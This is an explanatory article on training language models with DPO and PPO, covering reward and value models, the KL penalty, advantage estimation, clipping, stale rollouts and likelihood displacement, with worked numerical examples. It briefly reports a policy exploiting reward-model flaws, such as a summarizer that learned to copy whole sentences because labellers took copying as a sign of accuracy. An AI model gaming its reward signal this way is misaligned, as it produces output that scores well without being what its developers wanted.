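# Training language models with DPO and PPO: preference data, reward models and value models

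## What are DPO and PPO, and what does each need?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are two algorithms for tuning a language model on judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. Developers use them near the end of training, once the model can write fluently. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through a stage of this kind, which is generally called learning from preference feedback. It is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the judgements and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO does the tuning.

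A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Its first training, on a very large body of text, makes it good at continuing documents. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To teach the model to answer people, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them.

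Example answers are slow to write, and they don't show which of two passable replies is better. People can often judge that more easily than they can write an expert answer, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives as a reason for training on comparisons. DPO and PPO both start from such comparisons but use them quite differently.

### One pair, two methods

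A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For example, the prompt might be "Why does bread rise?" One answer is that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which stretches the dough. The other is that the oven melts the flour. A labeller chooses the yeast answer.

In DPO, the pair is used directly to train the language model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability (here, the actions are tokens). The training program computes the probability of each of the two stored answers under the policy and under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the yeast answer more probable relative to the flour answer than it is under the reference model. The policy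 doesn't generate any text during this process.

PPO uses the pair only to train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and a complete answer and outputs a single score. Training pushes the score for the yeast answer above the score for the flour answer. The developer then gives the policy a prompt, which may be the bread question or one that no labeller has seen, and the reward model scores the policy's new answer. A single score gives little information about individual tokens in a reply of several hundred, so PPO also trains a value model, or critic, to predict from each unfinished stretch of the answer how much reward the policy can expect. Comparing those predictions with what happened gives an estimate of which tokens helped. PPO then adjusts the policy slightly and repeats the cycle with new answers.

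Suppose halfway through training the policy starts to answer the bread question with a lecture on the history of baking. Under PPO, the reward model scores the lecture and the policy learns from the score. Under DPO, no stored pair contains the lecture, so training can affect it only indirectly. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, suspected that this limits exploration in DPO and could hurt the result. Answers sampled from the model as it trains are called on-policy data, and answers collected beforehand are called offline data.

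### The goal they share

For all that, the two methods aim at the same thing. Both seek a policy that earns a high reward without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here x is a prompt from a collection 𝒟, and y is a complete answer. The policy is π_θ, where θ is its weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reward for that answer is r(x, y). The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference model is π_ref.

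The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

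The coefficient β sets how heavily that departure is penalised. If β is 0.05 and the policy gives each of the hundred tokens in an answer twice the probability that the reference gives it, the penalty is 100 × 0.69 × 0.05, or roughly 3.5 points of reward, where 0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2. In the usual design of reward models, a gap of that size between two answers corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one. At this β, the policy therefore benefits from drifting that far only if the answer improves a great deal.

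The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the model it started from. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores are reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied, when they might otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring reply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

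DPO and PPO pursue this goal differently. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a program cannot simply compute the gradient of the reward through the sampled text. PPO instead treats writing as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the model samples answers and learns from their scores. DPO relies on the fact that the best policy for this formula can be written exactly in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that expression so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward. The equivalence between the two methods depends on an assumption about how preferences arise from underlying rewards and applies to the ideal solution, so actual DPO and PPO training runs on the same preference pairs can still produce different models.

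### Models in memory, data on disk

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trains, starting from the SFT model | Trains, starting from the SFT model |
| Reference model | Frozen | Frozen |
| Reward model | None | Learns from the pairs beforehand, then usually stays fixed |
| Value model | None | Trains alongside the policy |
| Preference pairs | Train the policy | Train the reward model |
| Unlabelled prompts | None | Supply the questions that the policy answers in training |

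If every model has 13 billion parameters, DPO holds 26 billion parameters in memory and PPO holds 52 billion. The models can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all their policies, which had up to 175 billion parameters. This saved computing power, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made such a large model a poor starting point for the value model. In some runs, Ivison and colleagues paired a 13-billion-parameter policy with a larger reward model of 70 billion parameters.

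Both teams initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model, though other implementations start from the SFT model or the base model. An implementation can also save resources by attaching a small extra output layer, called a value head, to the policy itself. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a 2023 newsletter post by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, noted that a popular open-source PPO library still did this, while many successful industrial recipes used a separate model.

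Training also takes longer with PPO than with DPO. During PPO, the policy writes answers, called rollouts, one token at a time, and in the runs of Ivison and colleagues this took more than 95% of the training time. With a policy and a reward model of 13 billion parameters each, PPO took three days on a 256-size pod of Google's TPUv3 processors, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. DPO took nine hours on the same dataset of about 60,000 pairs.

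The pairs have the same form for both methods. People or language models may write the answers, and either may judge which is better. Some datasets infer the preference from votes, treating a highly upvoted Reddit comment as chosen and a less popular one as rejected. DPO's derivation assumes that the stored answers came from the reference model, but developers who reuse a public dataset often don't have the model that wrote its answers. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues advised first training the reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch.

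PPO also needs prompts for the policy to train on, but these take less work to collect than preference data because nobody has to label them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models using about 13,000 prompts with example answers for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO. The reward model's data contained many more than 33,000 comparisons, because labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs.

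Some tasks need neither a reward model nor preference pairs. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution, and in coding, it can run tests. This verifiable reward replaces r(x, y), so PPO needs only prompts that come with a way to check the response.

### From simulated robots to reasoning models

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games, not on language. PPO was designed to take several learning steps from each batch of experience, where earlier methods of the same family took one, without changing the policy so much that it stopped working. To prevent such large changes, it limits how much an update can gain from changing the probability of any action.

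Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied PPO to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations, and their choices were used to train a reward model. PPO then trained the policy against that reward model, with the KL penalty. For style tasks, 5,000 choices were enough to produce a model whose text people preferred to the original's 86% of the time. For summarization, however, the model trained on 60,000 choices mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, possibly because labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

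InstructGPT turned this into the three-step pipeline of SFT, reward model and PPO, and extended it from a few narrow tasks to the requests that customers typed into OpenAI's system. Around 40 contractors supplied the example answers and rankings. They later preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Open-source developers adopted it quickly because its loss function added only four to six lines of code to existing training software. By the end of that year, the Allen Institute for AI had used it on a 70-billion-parameter model. Lambert, who worked on that model, attributed much of the success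 to an unusually low learning rate. He also wrote in Interconnects that he had not yet heard of a commercial model trained with DPO, and that he expected other variants to replace both DPO and PPO.

For PPO, that came partly true. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned value models, citing their memory use, added complexity and unreliable predictions. Value models have since returned in methods such as VAPO (2025) and SAO (2026), which report strong results against GRPO, although Wei and colleagues caution that most such comparisons cover a single batch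 size and a narrow range of tasks. Interest in value models has also grown because language models now work through tasks with dozens of steps, where every rollout takes a lot of compute and there is more to gain from learning as much as possible from each.

### The *Unpacking DPO and PPO* experiments

By 2024 developers were combining these components in so many ways that it was hard to tell which one made a model better. If a team changed its dataset and its algorithm together, it could not tell from the final score how much each change had contributed. Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, set out to vary four factors in turn: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts on which PPO trains the policy.

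They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an openly released model fine-tuned from Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. To compare datasets, they ran DPO on 14 of them. To compare algorithms, they ran DPO and PPO on identical labelled pairs from five datasets, cutting the larger sets to 60,908 pairs each. PPO also trained on text it generated itself, called rollouts. They then trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, each on a small and a large collection of pairs, and afterwards changed PPO's prompts, for instance to questions from the training set of a mathematics benchmark.

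Eleven benchmarks in six categories supplied the scores. The last column shows where the model stood before any preference training.

| Category | Benchmarks | SFT score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | GSM8k, Big Bench Hard | 47.8 |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 45.1 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 56.6 |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | 91.8 |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2, IFEval | 44.2 |
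| Average of the categories | | 56.8 |

The overall score is the average of the category scores, so TruthfulQA alone counts as much as the three instruction-following benchmarks together. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and also supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, one of the main training sets, so a model can score higher on AlpacaEval by learning what GPT-4 in particular prefers.

The team chose settings for both algorithms in pilot runs on two of the five datasets, settling on a β of 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for most PPO runs. They repeated the main recipe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which partly tests whether the findings hold beyond Llama 2. They tested only in English and did not collect new preferences as the policy changed, which Ziegler and colleagues had done for summaries in 2019.

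## How does PPO turn one score into an update for every token?

A reward model scores a finished answer, but PPO has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. It therefore treats writing an answer as a series of decisions. At position t, the policy chooses the next token, y_t, based on the state s_t, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. In each training step, PPO collects a batch of answers, estimates how much each token helped or hurt, and slightly adjusts the policy and the value model.

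### A reward for every token

First, the policy samples an answer to each prompt in the batch. The program records the probability the policy gave each sampled token, for use in the update. The reward model then gives each complete answer a score, r(x, y).

The KL penalty comes in at this point. The program can't average the penalty over every answer the policy might give, so it charges each token of the sampled answer for its own departure from the reference model and adds the score at the last token, T:

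$$r_t=\begin{cases}-\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\right) & t<T\\[4pt] -\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\right)+r(x,y) & t=T\end{cases}$$

At a β of 0.05, a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.035, while a token that is less likely under the policy receives a small bonus. Averaged over many answers, the penalties outweigh the bonuses because a KL divergence can't be negative.

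Most of the reward usually comes at the last token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and lists the reward for each token of one summary. The last token received 4.5 from the reward model, and every other token received only its KL penalty.

### Spreading the score with the value model

The simplest way to use these rewards is to credit each token with all the reward that comes after it. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. A dull opening sentence followed by an excellent explanation would get the same credit as the explanation. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that the noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action is mixed with the effects of all the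 others.

The value model reduces this noise. Before each token, it predicts the total reward still to come, V_t. Once the policy has written the token, the value model makes a new prediction from the longer text, and the difference shows whether the answer now looks more or less promising. This difference, plus any reward the token received, is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

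A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Ivison et al. and Huang et al. both set γ to 1 for language models, so it drops out of the calculations below. V is zero after the last token because there is no more reward to predict.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors from a token onwards, shrinking each one according to how far ahead it lies:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

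Suppose the policy generates a three-token answer and there is no KL penalty. The value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.8 before the third, and the finished answer scores 1.

| Token | Predicted value | Reward | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4705 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
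| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backwards, starting with the third token, whose advantage is its own TD error, 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the second token's advantage is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.39, and the first token's is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.4705.

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and each advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction before that token. With λ = 0, the program looks only one token ahead and uses the value model's prediction for the rest. Values in between give a weighted average of the advantages calculated by looking different numbers of tokens ahead. For the first token, looking one token ahead gives an advantage of 0.1, looking two ahead gives 0.3, and looking all the way to the reward gives 0.5. At λ = 0.95, the weights on these advantages are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, which again produces 0.4705.

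All three advantages are positive because the answer's score was higher than every value the value model predicted. If the answer had scored 0, the advantages at λ = 0.95 would have been −0.432, −0.56 and −0.8. PPO would have penalized the last token most, because the value model still predicted 0.8 just before it.

Lowering λ makes the update rely more on the value model's predictions. At λ = 1, the advantages push the policy in the right direction on average even if the predictions are poor, but they are noisy. Below 1, there is less noise, but errors in the predictions can bias the update. Schulman and colleagues considered this bias more dangerous than noise because collecting more data doesn't remove it. The effect of λ also depends on how many tokens follow. At λ = 0.95, the estimate based on the actual outcome carries 90% of the weight for the first of three tokens, but only about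 0.6% for a token with a hundred more between it and the last. The choice of λ is therefore closely linked to how the value model is initialized.

### Clipping the update

PPO now makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. To keep track of how far a token's probability has moved, it uses the ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

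where π_old is the policy as it was when it wrote the answer. This isn't the reference model, which enters only through the KL charge. (The appendix of Ivison and colleagues prints the reference model in the denominator of the ratio, but the original PPO formula has the old policy there.) Before the first update on a fresh answer, every ratio is 1. PPO then maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

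The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

The table shows what the policy gains from changing the probability of the example's second token, which has an advantage of 0.39 and an assumed original probability of 0.30.

| New probability | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Value in the objective |
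|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.312 | 0.195 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.585 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

Raising the token's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 increases the objective. Raising it further to 0.45 does not, so this token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2. The minimum in the formula matters when the probability falls. If updates for other tokens lower it to 0.15, the objective uses the unclipped value of 0.195, and the token's gradient still pushes the probability back up. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability brings no further gain once the ratio falls below 0.8, but if the ratio rises, the gradient still pushes the probability down.

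So clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further outside the range, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one. All tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one token can move another token's ratio well outside the range. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also points out that the ratio covers only the sampled token, so the probabilities of the alternatives can shift without affecting it.

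Clipping works much better than having no limit, at least on the seven small simulated robot tasks where Schulman and colleagues tested it in 2017. They scaled the results so that 0 meant a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. A penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy averaged 0.74 at best. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, which was negative because training on one task ended up far worse than random.

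### Fitting the value model

The same batch also trains the value model. For each position, the program compares the earlier prediction with the reward that followed, G_t, and minimizes the squared error:

$$L_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\tfrac12\left(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\right)^2\right]$$

Here φ denotes the value model's weights, and G_t is the sum of the token rewards from position t to the end. In the three-token example, G_t is 1 at every position, so the predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 give losses of 0.125, 0.08 and 0.02. Training pushes all three predictions up, most strongly at the first token. The next time the policy starts a similar answer, the value model predicts a higher value, so an answer that scores 1 gets a smaller advantage.

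Many implementations instead use a mixed target, the sum of the GAE advantage and the old prediction. With λ = 0.95, the targets are 0.9705, 0.99 and 1. Wei and colleagues describe a variant called decoupled GAE, in which the value model's λ is set separately from the policy's and is typically 1.

The value model has to change with the policy, because its predictions are only meaningful for the policy that writes the rest of the answer. If it lags behind, the policy trains on unreliable advantages.

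### The settings that keep training stable

These formulas leave many settings unspecified, and PPO is sensitive to some of them. The two groups below both got PPO to train well with quite different settings.

| Setting | Ivison and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and task | Tülu 2 13B, general requests | Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, summaries |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 53 tokens |
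| Answers in a batch | 64 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 |
| Passes over the set of prompts | 1 | About 8.6 |
| β | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a large reward model | 0.05 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward for an unfinished answer | −10 | −1 |
| Reward normalization | No | Yes |
| Advantage whitening | Yes | Yes |

The reward model was trained to score only complete answers, so its score isn't meaningful when the policy reaches the length limit before writing an end-of-text token. Both groups replace that score with a fixed negative number, which is known as the EOS ("end of sequence") trick. This trains the policy to finish its answers and also discourages long ones.

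The right penalty depends on the scale of the reward model. In one example from Huang and colleagues, their largest reward model gave an ordinary summary from an SFT model a score of −3.4. With a penalty of −1, leaving that summary unfinished would have scored higher. A penalty of −10 is safer in this respect.

A reward model is trained only on differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues normalized rewards by subtracting a constant from every score so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ivison and colleagues skipped this step and found that PPO worked well with reward models whose scores covered very different ranges.

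One reason may be advantage whitening, which both groups apply. Whitening subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation, so the size of the update depends less on the scale of the rewards. If the three tokens in the example made up a whole batch, their advantages of 0.4705, 0.39 and 0.2 would become about 1.03, 0.32 and −1.35. The third token would lose probability even though it turned out better than expected, because the other two exceeded expectations by more. In a real batch with thousands of tokens, the average is usually closer to zero and such reversals matter less.

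Some implementations also whiten the token rewards, dividing them by their standard deviation before computing advantages. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them less often. But among summaries of equal length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening the rewards seems to have hurt the results mainly by making the summaries shorter.

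β can stay fixed or adapt during training. In the adaptive scheme of Schulman and colleagues, the program measures the KL divergence after each update. It halves the coefficient if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. Their version limited the distance from the old policy. In language-model training a similar controller can hold the distance from the reference model near a chosen value. Most recent implementations have dropped it, and of the five kinds of open-source code that Ivison and colleagues compared, only one adapts β. With a fixed β, developers have to search for a good value, which also determines how hard the policy can push against flaws in the reward model.

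The two groups disagree most about repeated passes over a batch. Clipping is meant to let PPO take several steps on the same data, and Huang and colleagues took four. Ivison and colleagues found that more than one pass made training unstable, and that going through the set of prompts more than once brought no improvement and sometimes caused a complete collapse. Ivison and colleagues had more varied tasks and answers up to twenty times as long, which could explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

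In their main runs, training made one pass over each batch of 64, and the whole batch fit into a single update, so the policy took exactly one step on each answer. Every ratio was therefore still 1 when the program computed the update, and clipping, PPO's best-known feature, had no effect. The method amounted to a plain policy-gradient method with a value model and a KL penalty.

For the ratios to start at exactly 1, developers also have to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives a token slightly different probabilities each time, which distorts both the ratios and the KL penalties.

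### What happens when the answers are old

Generating answers takes up most of the training time, and generating 512 in parallel takes little longer than generating 64, so large batches can save time. Ivison and colleagues tried generating 512 answers at once while still using 64 for each update, so each batch supplied eight updates. By the eighth update, the policy was learning from answers generated by a version of itself from seven updates earlier.

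At first this destabilized training badly. Like most PPO code, theirs computed token probabilities and values once for the whole batch, and the value model learned too slowly for the stored values to give reliable advantages. They fixed this by recomputing both before each update, though the answers were still old. They then compared four runs with the same number of updates.

| Prompts in a batch | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average score |
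|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The larger batch made training five times as fast but lowered the score by 0.6 points. Ivison and colleagues concluded that fully fresh answers justify the slower training, and used batches of 64 everywhere else. But the evidence for a real loss is weak. They report one run per setting, and elsewhere they give 62.2 for the same configuration that scores 61.7 here, a difference almost as large as the drop they attribute to stale answers. The run with four answers per prompt recovered half of the loss, but it also used each batch for only four updates, so fresher answers may have helped as much as additional ones.

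The trade-off has become more important as answers have grown longer and models have begun to use tools. In synchronous training, the next step can't begin until the slowest answer is complete, so much of the hardware sits idle. Asynchronous systems let some machines write answers continuously while others update the policy. According to *Relax* (2026), AReaL, a fully asynchronous system from 2025 that uses a modified version of PPO, sped up training by up to 2.77 times.

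The drawback is that answers come from many different versions of the policy. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a limit K on how many versions old an answer may be. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while the policy is generating an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits to be used in training. Long answers build up more of the first kind, so a system that discards the oldest answers may lose answers to the hardest problems.

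PPO's ratio corrects for some of the mismatch by comparing the current policy with the version that generated the answer. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *COPC* that this leaves the advantages uncorrected. An early token's advantage depends on the rest of the answer, which the old policy generated. If the current policy would finish the answer differently, that advantage is out of date, and adjusting the token's ratio doesn't fix it.

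Their method also weights the later TD errors in the GAE sum by their clipped ratios. Suppose the current policy is less likely to write the third token in the three-token example, with a ratio of 0.8. The second token's advantage then falls from 0.39 to 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.352, because part of its credit came from a continuation that has become less likely. For the policy update, they replace clipping with masking, which ignores a token when its ratio leaves the permitted range. Wei and colleagues also use masking in their language-model runs, with a wide range of 0.5 to 5.

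Hu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with tools and on search tasks, and it beat the best competing asynchronous method by 2.03 and 2.77 points respectively. In the search runs, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, while theirs remained stable. Ordinary GAE, with everything else unchanged, did worse on both tasks, which supports their claim that old continuations distort the advantages. The gains held even when the answers were 64 steps old, and each step was roughly 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous PPO.

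## How does DPO learn from preferences without a reward model?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by starting from the exact solution to the objective it shares with PPO and working backwards to a loss that can be computed from stored preference pairs.

### From the shared goal to a loss

For a single prompt x, the goal is the average reward minus the KL penalty. Combining the two terms under one logarithm gives

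$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right]$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so training can improve the objective only by bringing that policy closer to π*. The optimal policy for this objective is therefore π*, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

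β determines how fast the factor grows. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the yeast answer and the flour answer to the bread question, and the yeast answer's reward is 0.3 higher. At a β of 0.1, the best policy writes the yeast answer e³, or about 20, times as often as the flour answer. At a β of 1, the best policy writes the yeast answer only 1.35 times as often.

This formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

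$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about how preferences arise from rewards, uses only the difference between two rewards. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer y_w (the "winner") to answer y_l (the "loser") as

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

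Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain β log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a handful of probabilities that the program can compute. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* and makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

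Researchers usually train a reward model with this same loss, with the model's scores in place of the scaled log-ratios, so they call β log(π_θ / π_ref) the policy's implicit reward for an answer.

A reward written in this form can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that every reward function can be put in the DPO form this way. But the derivation assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires a reference model that gives every answer some probability, training that reaches the minimum of the loss, and pairs that cover enough answers to determine the reward of all of them. A dataset with two answers per prompt covers far too few answers to do this.

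Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where DPO leads if labellers don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The policy then favours whatever is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO and PPO can produce very different policies in this case.

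### What one pair does to the policy

The gradient shows how a pair changes the weights. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The σ term in front weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would be preferred. A pair that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order therefore gets a large weight, and a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin gets almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

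The table shows some cases with β = 0.1. The first two columns give the change in each answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and the margin is β times the difference between them.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| −3 | −6 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| −10 | +10 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
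| +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

In the second row, the policy has become about 7 times as likely to write the chosen answer. In the third, it has become 20 times less likely to write the chosen answer and 400 times less likely to write the rejected one. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference. The loss can therefore keep falling while the policy becomes less and less likely to give the answer that labellers preferred.

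### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers or large datasets, but Razin and colleagues produced it with one prompt and two single-token answers. They briefly fine-tuned three small models to give the chosen reply to statements that a model can agree or disagree with, then ran DPO on a single statement. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs with different statements.

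| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Contrary tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as a lowercase version, which is harmless. The other rows are more worrying. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it answer "Yes".

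This happens because of how a model picks a token. It compares its internal state, a long list of numbers, with a similar list for each token in the vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probability. Training on "No" over "Never" pushes the state towards the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what these two similar words share, and what is left can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

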